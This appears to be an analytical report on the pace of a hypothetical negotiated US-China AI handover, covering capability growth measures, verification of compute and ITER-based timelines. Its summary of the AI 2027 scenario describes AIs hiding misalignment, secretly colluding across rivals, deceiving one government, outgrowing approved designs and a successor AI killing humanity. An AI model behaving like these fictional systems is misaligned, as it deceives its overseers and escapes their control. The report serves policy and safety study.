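# The pace of a negotiated AI handover while AI capabilities keep growing

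## What is a negotiated AI handover, and how could it be overtaken?

In a negotiated AI handover, rival powers replace their separate AI systems, in stages, with one system that they design and build together, called the *successor*. A *national system* is a frontier AI system, one of the most capable in existence, controlled by one of the parties or by a company in its jurisdiction. The *agreed design* sets out in writing what the successor is for, what it may do and how capable it may be. During the handover, tasks and authority pass from the national systems to the successor, probably over several years.

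No powers have ever negotiated an AI handover. Claims about its proper pace therefore rest on indirect evidence, such as measurements of AI progress, formal models of agreements, proposals for slowing AI, bargaining theory and a few long joint projects in other fields. The best-known description of a handover comes from a work of fiction that its writers offer as a forecast. AI keeps improving while the diplomats and engineers work, and it may improve enough to make the agreement obsolete before they have carried it out.

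### Why rivals might want one successor

*AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates the case against racing. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. In one of the scenario's two endings, their systems are about equally capable by December 2027, but OpenBrain has five times the compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI). AIs do all the AI research on both sides by then, so brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. China's leaders fear that they will never catch up, and they consider war if they cannot get a mutual slowdown. Racing also makes it harder to be cautious. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned (has goals other than those its makers intended), but it cannot slow down to find out without falling further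 behind.

If both powers instead stopped racing but kept their own systems permanently, each would have to keep making sure that the other's system was not secretly improving or preparing an attack. In the scenario, the two sides hack and sabotage each other throughout, and American attacks alone slow DeepCent by about 25% at first and 40% later. A single successor that both sides had built and inspected would remove much of the reason for hacking and sabotage, though nobody has tested this argument about incentives.

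One serious objection is that a power that expects to win has little reason to sign. When China offers large concessions for a pause in the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues. Another is that a single successor makes everything depend on one design. If that design is faulty, no rival system remains to detect the fault or resist.

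Other joint arrangements would stop short of a handover. The scenario's diplomats discuss a pause, an international inspectorate and a merger of both countries' research into one project, but adopt none of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues blame the failure on politics more than technology. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes that the available verification tools can guarantee the other's honesty. A joint research project could run for decades beside the national systems, whereas a handover ends when the parties retire those systems.

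### What the stages could be

A *stage* is one step of the handover that ends with a check the parties must pass before they begin the next. No draft treaty lists the stages, so the following sequence is an inference from what any such replacement would need.

1. Agree the design. Negotiators write down the successor's purpose, its permitted tasks and the ceiling on its capability, in terms precise enough for engineers to test.
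2. Build the successor, with engineers from every party training it on hardware that every party can inspect.
3. Test it. Each party examines the successor separately, for ordinary faults and for hidden loyalty to the other side.
4. Transfer tasks. The successor takes over work from the national systems, presumably beginning where a failure would be cheap and leaving military and intelligence work until late.
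5. Retire the national systems. The parties shut them down and turn the chips over to the successor. This is the hardest step to undo.

Each party keeps a working national AI system until the last step of the handover. It can fall back on that system if the successor performs worse than expected, but it could also use the system to cheat.

How long the steps can safely take depends on how fast AI improves. It improves through more compute and through *algorithmic progress*, which means better methods that give the same capability for less compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that algorithms accounted for about half of AI progress at the time they wrote, so inspectors who only counted chips would miss much of that progress.

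A *doubling time* is the time in which a chosen measure of AI capability doubles. Evaluators have measured different doubling times for different skills. Over a three-year handover, a measure that doubles every two years rises nearly threefold, while one that doubles every six months rises 64-fold.

Doubling times may shrink once AI does the research. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing human experts in every field. The scenario fits most of takeoff into 2027, but its writers think it plausible that the process could run up to five times faster or slower, which gives a range from about ten weeks to five years. In their example of such acceleration, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year until AI makes research a hundred times faster. The cost then halves every 3.65 days. Diminishing returns set in after five to ten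 halvings, by which time the cost has fallen by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000, within some 18 to 37 days. A three-month stage that began just before such a burst would end well after it.

The parties might respond with a *freeze*, an agreed halt to capability growth for the national systems, the successor or both. A looser *speed limit* would let capabilities grow, but no faster than a set pace. Slowdowns have also been proposed outside any handover. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040.

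### Consensus-1, the successor in *AI 2027*

The scenario splits in late 2027 into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Both include a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1, though in different circumstances.

In the race ending, OpenBrain presses on with Agent-5, which is misaligned and hides it. By 2029 the United States and China have built enormous arsenals of AI-designed weapons. As a way out, their superintelligences (AIs far beyond the best humans in every field) propose that both be replaced by a "consensus" successor, programmed to promote the flourishing of both countries and everyone else. The two AIs design this successor, Consensus-1, and its hardware together. America then replaces all its chips running Agent-5, under international monitoring, and China follows a similar procedure. The scenario places this in 2029 but gives no stages or duration. The deal is a sham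 because, although the two AIs really do compromise, both are misaligned and Consensus-1 inherits their distorted values. In mid-2030 it kills almost all of humanity.

In the slowdown ending, which is much more detailed, OpenBrain rebuilds its AI to be more transparent, and by April 2028 it has Safer-4, a superintelligence that obeys its American masters. In July its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. The two AIs agree on a private treaty and a public one that serves as a decoy. They will design Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty regardless of later orders or retraining, and hardware that can run nothing else. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese leadership only about the decoy.

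The chip replacement begins in August 2028. Chip factories convert to making tamper-evident chips that can only run treaty-compliant AIs. Both countries upgrade their data centres in increments, timed so that they finish at about the same time and neither gains by backing out. According to the scenario, the whole process takes "several months". The new chips are a significant minority of the total by October, but the scenario gives no completion date.

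On this account, the swap is stable because it doesn't depend on finding every chip. Once a large majority of chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that broke the treaty would first have to defeat its own infrastructure. In an example from an appendix, a party that defects when the replacement is 30% complete faces the 30% of its own machines that now uphold the treaty, as well as all of its adversary's machines. The protection is therefore weakest at the start and grows as more chips are replaced.

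Several features of the story limit what readers can learn from it about a handover between governments. In both endings, the AIs write the agreed design and humans approve it, in China's case based on false information. The slowdown ending also turns out badly for the Chinese government, which the AIs help bring down in about 2030, and a world government under obvious American control follows. The treaty does not include a freeze. Robots, factories and new technologies keep multiplying during the replacement, and in 2029 Americans are consulting an "ever-evolving" descendant of Safer-4, which seems inconsistent with a deal to replace the old AIs. According to one appendix, the scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation, and according to another, its uncertainty rises sharply after 2026.

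Consensus-1 returns in a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, where a reader's comment describes it as a kind of police force that would hold one AI to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%. The older AIs survive under a common enforcer in that scenario, but they would not survive in a handover.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has Safer-2 in January 2028, Safer-3 in February and Safer-4 in April, so a new generation arrives every month or two. Replacing the chips takes several months. At that rate, a handover would last longer than the AI generation it was meant to replace, even with superintelligences running the logistics. The figures are invented, but any real agreement would have to compare the length of a stage with the interval between AI generations.

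### Three ways to be overtaken

*National systems outgrow the planned successor.* Suppose the two governments in the scenario had agreed in January 2028 on a successor as capable as Safer-2, the best American system at the time. Three months later, Safer-4 is vastly better than the top humans in every domain. The successor would be two generations out of date before the first chip factory had converted, and a government that retired its national system on schedule would give up far more capability than it gained. This could happen without any cheating if the agreement fixed the successor's capability level and the parties carried it out slowly.

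*One party advances secretly.* A *secret advance* is capability work that one party hides in breach of the agreement. Suppose both sides have frozen their declared systems, but one keeps a hidden site with a tenth of its declared compute. If its researchers halve the compute needed for a given capability every six months, the hidden site can match the frozen system after about 20 months and then pass it. If AI speeds up the research so that each halving takes two months, the site needs less than seven months. These rates are only illustrative, but they show why the danger depends on the speed of algorithmic progress as well as on how many chips a party can hide. In the scenario, infrastructure running Consensus-1 would find hidden data centres, but this helps only once most of the replacement is done.

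*The successor outgrows its agreed design.* The parties test a system, approve it and give it authority, and it then becomes something they never tested. This happens to Agent-5 in the race ending, although Agent-5 is a national system. Its overseers grant it more autonomy at the end of 2027. By mid-2028 its copies, thinking at roughly 200 times human speed, have lived through the equivalent of a century, and Agent-5 has finished rewiring its own brain. The overseers' approval still stands, but the system they approved no longer exists. Consensus-1, in the same ending, fails for a different reason, because it never matched its published aim. Better tests might have helped there, but shorter stages would not have.

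The remedies interfere with one another. Letting the successor grow to keep up with the national systems moves it away from the design the parties agreed on. Freezing the national systems protects that design, but it also gives a hidden programme a fixed level of capability to surpass and more to gain by surpassing it.

### Where diplomacy stands

No government has proposed a jointly built successor. The United States and China, the two countries such a proposal would concern most, have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

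In September 2026, China and the United States discussed AI in their regular trade consultations for the first time, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. The dialogue's name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. The Chinese version of the announcement uses "AI" throughout, as shown in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),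 which quotes both versions. Neither version mentions capability limits, inspections or joint development.

Both governments promised another exchange, the Americans "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that work on a new round of talks had begun and that the two governments were setting up direct channels for warnings. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the talks were still due that month and that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether the talks then took place.

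The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump asked for more cooperation on super intelligence, according to the Chinese state news agency's readout in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. The same day, Trump declared his opposition to global AI regulation, which EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasted with Xi's appeal.

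The statement on military AI came a day later, when Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese readout has only the broader phrase about human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work by the end of November.

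In the same interview, Bessent insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead over China. That week the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

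## How fast would AI improve while a handover is under way?

AI improved quickly in 2026, but measurements differ on how quickly and on whether the pace is rising. Negotiators planning a three-year handover starting in January 2027 would have to extrapolate the rate of progress to the end of 2029 from figures that cover only a few years and mostly concern programming and mathematics.

### The length of task that AI can finish

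The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model runs. Horizons at 80% success are shorter but have also grown exponentially, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

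METR's early estimate was that time horizons double about every seven months, but they have grown faster than that in models released since 2024. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the current doubling time at four months, and his colleague Eli Lifland put it at four and a half. Their earlier estimate was five and a half. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the doubling time in the plot before the update was four months and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Four months is therefore a reasonable current figure for coding.

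The models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Analysts can estimate the doubling time more precisely than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimates for a single model can be even less certain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If horizons double every four months, progress from the bottom of that range to the top would take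 about 15 months. Inspectors using this test could not have certified that the model was below a 20-hour ceiling.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons of this kind with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, the horizons implied by the models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At a four-month doubling time, a constant 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only about 20 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that is right, the doubling time for real research work is longer than four months.

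### Evidence of acceleration up to early 2026

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined whether progress had sped up on four measures: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. They then fitted each curve to the early data only and checked how well it predicted the next six months.

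Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

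WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained models for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Such tasks suit *reinforcement learning*, the phase of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Diplomacy, military planning and treaty administration have no such automatic check, and Epoch AI's result does not show that AI progress has sped up in those areas.

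### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

A model learns to predict text during *pretraining*, which comes before reinforcement learning. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data. Researchers often express loss as *perplexity*, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions of the next word or word fragment are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options.

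In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure for developers and published the company's own figures (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of models and their training data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

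Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as evidence that pretraining has not hit a ceiling. They are weaker evidence that the new rate will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and then the accumulated human research and unused computing power took effect at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The bend may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen data is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported that the researcher Toby Ord has questioned the shape of the curve, but doubted Ord's objection. Data from a second developer would help, and Kaplan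 (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

### Why the measures disagree, and what a doubling means

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different phases of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Likewise, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their time horizons grew many times over. Parties monitoring only loss in those years would have concluded that AI had stalled.

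The pattern reversed in 2026, when loss fell much faster but ECI and a similar METR index stayed on trend. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one fragment at a time, whereas a model working on a task can write pages of reasoning and correct itself.

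None of these scales measures AI progress in units of power. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

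A benchmark index cannot meaningfully double. In Epoch AI's mathematics index, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Raising θ by a fixed amount multiplies the odds of success on a question by a fixed factor. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 150 to GPT-5, so a model that scored 300 would not be twice as capable as one that scored 150.

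In a rivalry, a gain in AI capability matters if it lets one side's system do something the other side cannot counter. Such an ability might come from a small gain on any of these scales and be missing after a large one. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published its figures.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

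In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data. Capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up, tentatively, to AI doing AI research, and observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises these findings. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.)

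Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The case for a sustained speed-up relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement.

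In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist questioned whether AI-assisted research caused the 2025 speed-up. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had caused a second acceleration, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company sped up only once. Anthropic may have got its gains from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If so, the 2025 speed-up gives little reason to expect another.

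In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps improve AI, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and linked it to a faster launch schedule (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

However, more frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress. AI that helps engineers debug and train models might let a company release them more often without raising its yearly rate of improvement. Epoch AI interpolated between releases to avoid mistaking a busier schedule for faster progress.

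### Feedback against scarce experiments

A simple model shows when AI research would accelerate by itself. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings *r* doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that twice the efficiency allows twice as much research. If *C* is cumulative effort, it then grows at a rate proportional to *C*ʳ. The value of *r* decides what follows:

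- If *r* equals 1, growth is a steady exponential, with a constant doubling time.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. This is accelerating growth, and without some other limit the curve would reach infinity at a finite date.
- If *r* is below 1, doublings take longer and longer. Growth continues, but after a while it may look like a plateau.

A complete plateau would require some other limit, such as a shortage of useful data or of money for chips. Progress from reinforcement learning could also slow. While it used a small share of training compute, developers could multiply that share without adding much to the total, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up much of the budget.

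The main argument for slower growth is that progress depends on experiments, which the model leaves out. Researchers have to test ideas on chips, and having more ideas doesn't increase the supply of chips. METR studied this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors need very roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR ran AI agents on the same problem and estimated the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agents. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,000, depending on the AI model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, while the apparent gains that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 pursued were only statistical noise.

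Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's runs. If the true share is 80% and AI makes everything else free, a research budget would buy only 1.25 times as much research. METR warned, though, that its setup probably wasted experiments. Stronger models have also appeared since.

AI could also ease the compute shortage by reliably choosing more informative experiments, which would yield more information from the same chips. This is the most direct answer to the view that scarce compute will cancel out the gains from automation, because it makes better use of the compute itself.

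Models may be slow to develop such judgment. Newsroom America notes that developers cannot easily use reinforcement learning to teach a model to choose research directions, because success takes a long time to confirm. The models' poor results in designing evaluations also suggest that progress may be slow. Better judgment would not remove the limit altogether, because it cannot shorten the training runs that are still necessary. METR notes that developers may learn how well a pretraining method works on a frontier model only after spending millions of dollars on compute.

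### Forecasts of takeoff

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved up their medians, by about a year and a half, for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

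Kokotajlo wrote that the automated coder would arrive in 2028 if events continued at roughly 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. If the scenario's one-year takeoff also ran at that speed, it would last about 18 months, but this is an extrapolation.

Later forecasts based on Anthropic's data have shorter timelines. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's measured speed-up is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

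Thomas Kwa of METR reached a much later date with a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's model. It predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to the summary in METR's *Notes*. Kwa published the prediction in February 2026, before the Anthropic assessment and the recent fall in loss.

If a handover ran from January 2027 to December 2029, Todd's dates would put the automation of research in the first year. Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding would fall about halfway through, and Lifland's would fall about six months after the end. On Kwa's forecast, the handover would end at least two years before automation was nearly complete. These forecasters use overlapping evidence, so their dates differ more because they disagree about feedback than because they disagree about current measurements.

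### Growth over 36 months

A seven-month doubling time gives about 5.1 doublings in a three-year handover, or a roughly 35-fold increase. A four-month doubling time gives nine doublings, or a 512-fold increase. The table adds three variants that begin at the four-month pace. All of these figures are calculated from assumed rates.

| Assumed path | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
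|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 7-month doubling | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 35-fold |
| Steady 4-month doubling | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| 4-month doubling for a year, then 7-month | 8-fold | 26-fold | 86-fold |
| 4-month doubling for a year, then a plateau | 8-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| First doubling in 4 months, each later one 10% quicker | 10-fold | about 420-fold | about 3.8 million-fold |

If the national systems start with a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, the steady rates would extend it 35-fold, to tasks that take a person about 14 working weeks, or 512-fold, to tasks that take about four working years. Either way, a successor designed to match the national systems at signing would be far behind them by the end, unless the agreement let the successor improve or held the national systems back.

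The multiples do not mean that a national system would be 35 or 512 times as powerful or dangerous as when the parties signed. The measure itself might stop working, because METR cannot easily time people on tasks that take four years. Real progress also comes in jumps, when developers finish new models. The last row is the least realistic, because its doublings would become infinitely fast after 40 months, and the limits on compute and experiments would take effect well before then.

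Inspectors who monitored the agreement using time horizons alone might not know until the final year whether AI was on the steady or the accelerating path. After 12 months, time horizons would have grown 8-fold with steady four-month doubling and 10-fold on the accelerating path, a difference well within the error of current time-horizon tests. After 24 months, they would be between six and seven times as high on the accelerating path as on the steady one, but that ratio is still smaller than the ratio between the upper and lower ends of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

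## How long does each stage of a handover need?

Some parts of a handover take time even with very capable AI. Legislatures have to vote, builders have to connect data centres to power, and the parties have to watch the successor at work before they trust it with more responsibility. The closest evidence on how long these steps take comes from research on verifying AI agreements, from data-centre construction, from outside testing of AI models, and from ITER, a fusion machine that the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in France.

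### Negotiating and ratifying the design

Joint design talks can take decades. According to ITER's *History*, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the project to Ronald Reagan in November 1985, conceptual design began in 1988, and the members approved a final design in 2001. They agreed on a site in 2005 and signed the treaty in November 2006, 21 years after the proposal.

Negotiators of an AI handover would be in much more of a hurry. AI could help them draft clauses, compare versions and look for loopholes, but each government would still have to decide what ceiling on the successor's capability it would accept. Six months is a guess at the minimum for negotiations, and it assumes that the leaders on both sides already want a deal.

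The evidence on ratification is better. The ITER treaty took 11 months from signature to entry into force, since all seven members had to ratify it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which restricted nuclear testing, took about nine weeks, but it was short and put no foreign inspectors on anyone's soil. A treaty that opened data centres to a rival's inspectors would probably meet more resistance at home. Some preparation can start early, though. The first ITER teams moved to the site in late 2005, about a year before the treaty was signed.

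### Declaring and inspecting compute

Each party would next declare its AI chips and let the other side check the declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how inspectors could establish where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether test results really come from the model in use. It assumes strong political support for the agreement, but also a cheating state that would spend billions of dollars to evade it. The table gives the paper's estimates for some of the main methods.

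| Method | What inspectors would learn | Time until usable |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, physical counts, satellite images | Where the declared chips are, and whether large new sites are going up | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | That no group can join a large training run | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored gates and perimeters | Whether chips enter or leave a data centre | Under 2 years |
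| Re-running samples of logged work in a data centre both sides trust | Whether the chips did what their owner declared | 1–5 years |
| Servers that time a chip's replies | Roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years |
| Secure processor in a tamper-proof box beside an existing chip | Where the chip is or what it is doing | 1–2 years, plus about 1 to produce and fit |
| AI chips with such safeguards built in | The same, with stronger security | 3–5 years |

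A limit on data links would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but they could not share the much larger updates needed to train one model across thousands of chips. The limit requires no access to secret code, which is a big advantage between rivals. Scher and Thiergart warn that better ways of training across scattered sites could defeat it.

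Scher and Thiergart's estimates date from November 2024, but the longer ones have probably not shrunk by two years since then. In 2026 the think tank IFP wrote that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, even on an optimistic count, and that most of the promising methods had no working prototype. It concluded that a reliable international deal today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also consider some hardware controls unready. However, they took most of their list of methods from Scher and Thiergart, so their agreement adds little evidence.

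A handover that began in 2027 would therefore depend on human inspectors, cameras and seals. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace missing technology, but this requires governments to admit foreigners to buildings that hold some of their most sensitive secrets.

Six months is a plausible minimum for the first count at declared sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 sites held 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026. If the rest were of similar size, there would be about 200 sites in total, and there are probably more because the unlisted ones are likely to be smaller. Ten teams, each covering one site a week, would need 20 weeks to visit 200 sites, plus time to recruit and train the inspectors. The count would not rule out undeclared sites, since millions of chips were sold before anyone kept a central register.

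### Building shared facilities

The parties also need a data center to train the successor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for large American sites to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million homes. The one-year figure is the developer's projection.

Smaller sites can be much quicker. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, which needs about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* treats that as exceptional and puts the usual time at one to two years. A very large power plant takes two to three years and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five, so a handover that needed its own chip factory would have to start by building it.

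Even companies racing each other miss their dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site to pass a gigawatt in May 2026. A year later, Epoch AI put the site's computing equipment at 676 megawatts, or roughly 880 with cooling and other overheads. Local politics can also slow construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* mentions that Lordstown, which hosts one of OpenAI's planned sites, has banned future data centres.

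The quickest option is to convert a building that already has power and cooling. In its estimates of construction times, Epoch AI allows about 150 days from a finished roof to first operation for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, so a conversion is possible in six months.

These figures exclude the time two rivals would need to make sure that neither had tampered with the building, chips or network. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". IFP wants the United States to coordinate a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify, and expects this to take several rounds of prototypes.

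### ITER's record

Early projections for the ITER fusion reactor had construction ending in 2016 and experiments beginning in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives 2018 as the original date for *first plasma*, the first test with superheated gas in the reactor. In 2016 the members moved first plasma to 2025 and planned to run the reactor on its final fuel, deuterium and tritium, from 2035. Under the schedule in ITER (2024), research starts in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039.

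The start of deuterium-tritium operation has slipped by four years since the 2016 plan, which is a better measure of the latest delay than the jump from 2025 to 2034. The 2025 date was for first plasma, a brief, low-energy test of little scientific value, whereas the machine that starts up in 2034 should be much more complete.

ITER's managers blame the pandemic, components that nobody had made before, quality problems and optimistic planning. The ITER Council's list of causes includes defects in sections of the reactor vessel and in cooling pipes. A design change, lining the vessel with tungsten instead of beryllium, added about $1 billion to the cost, by an American government estimate.

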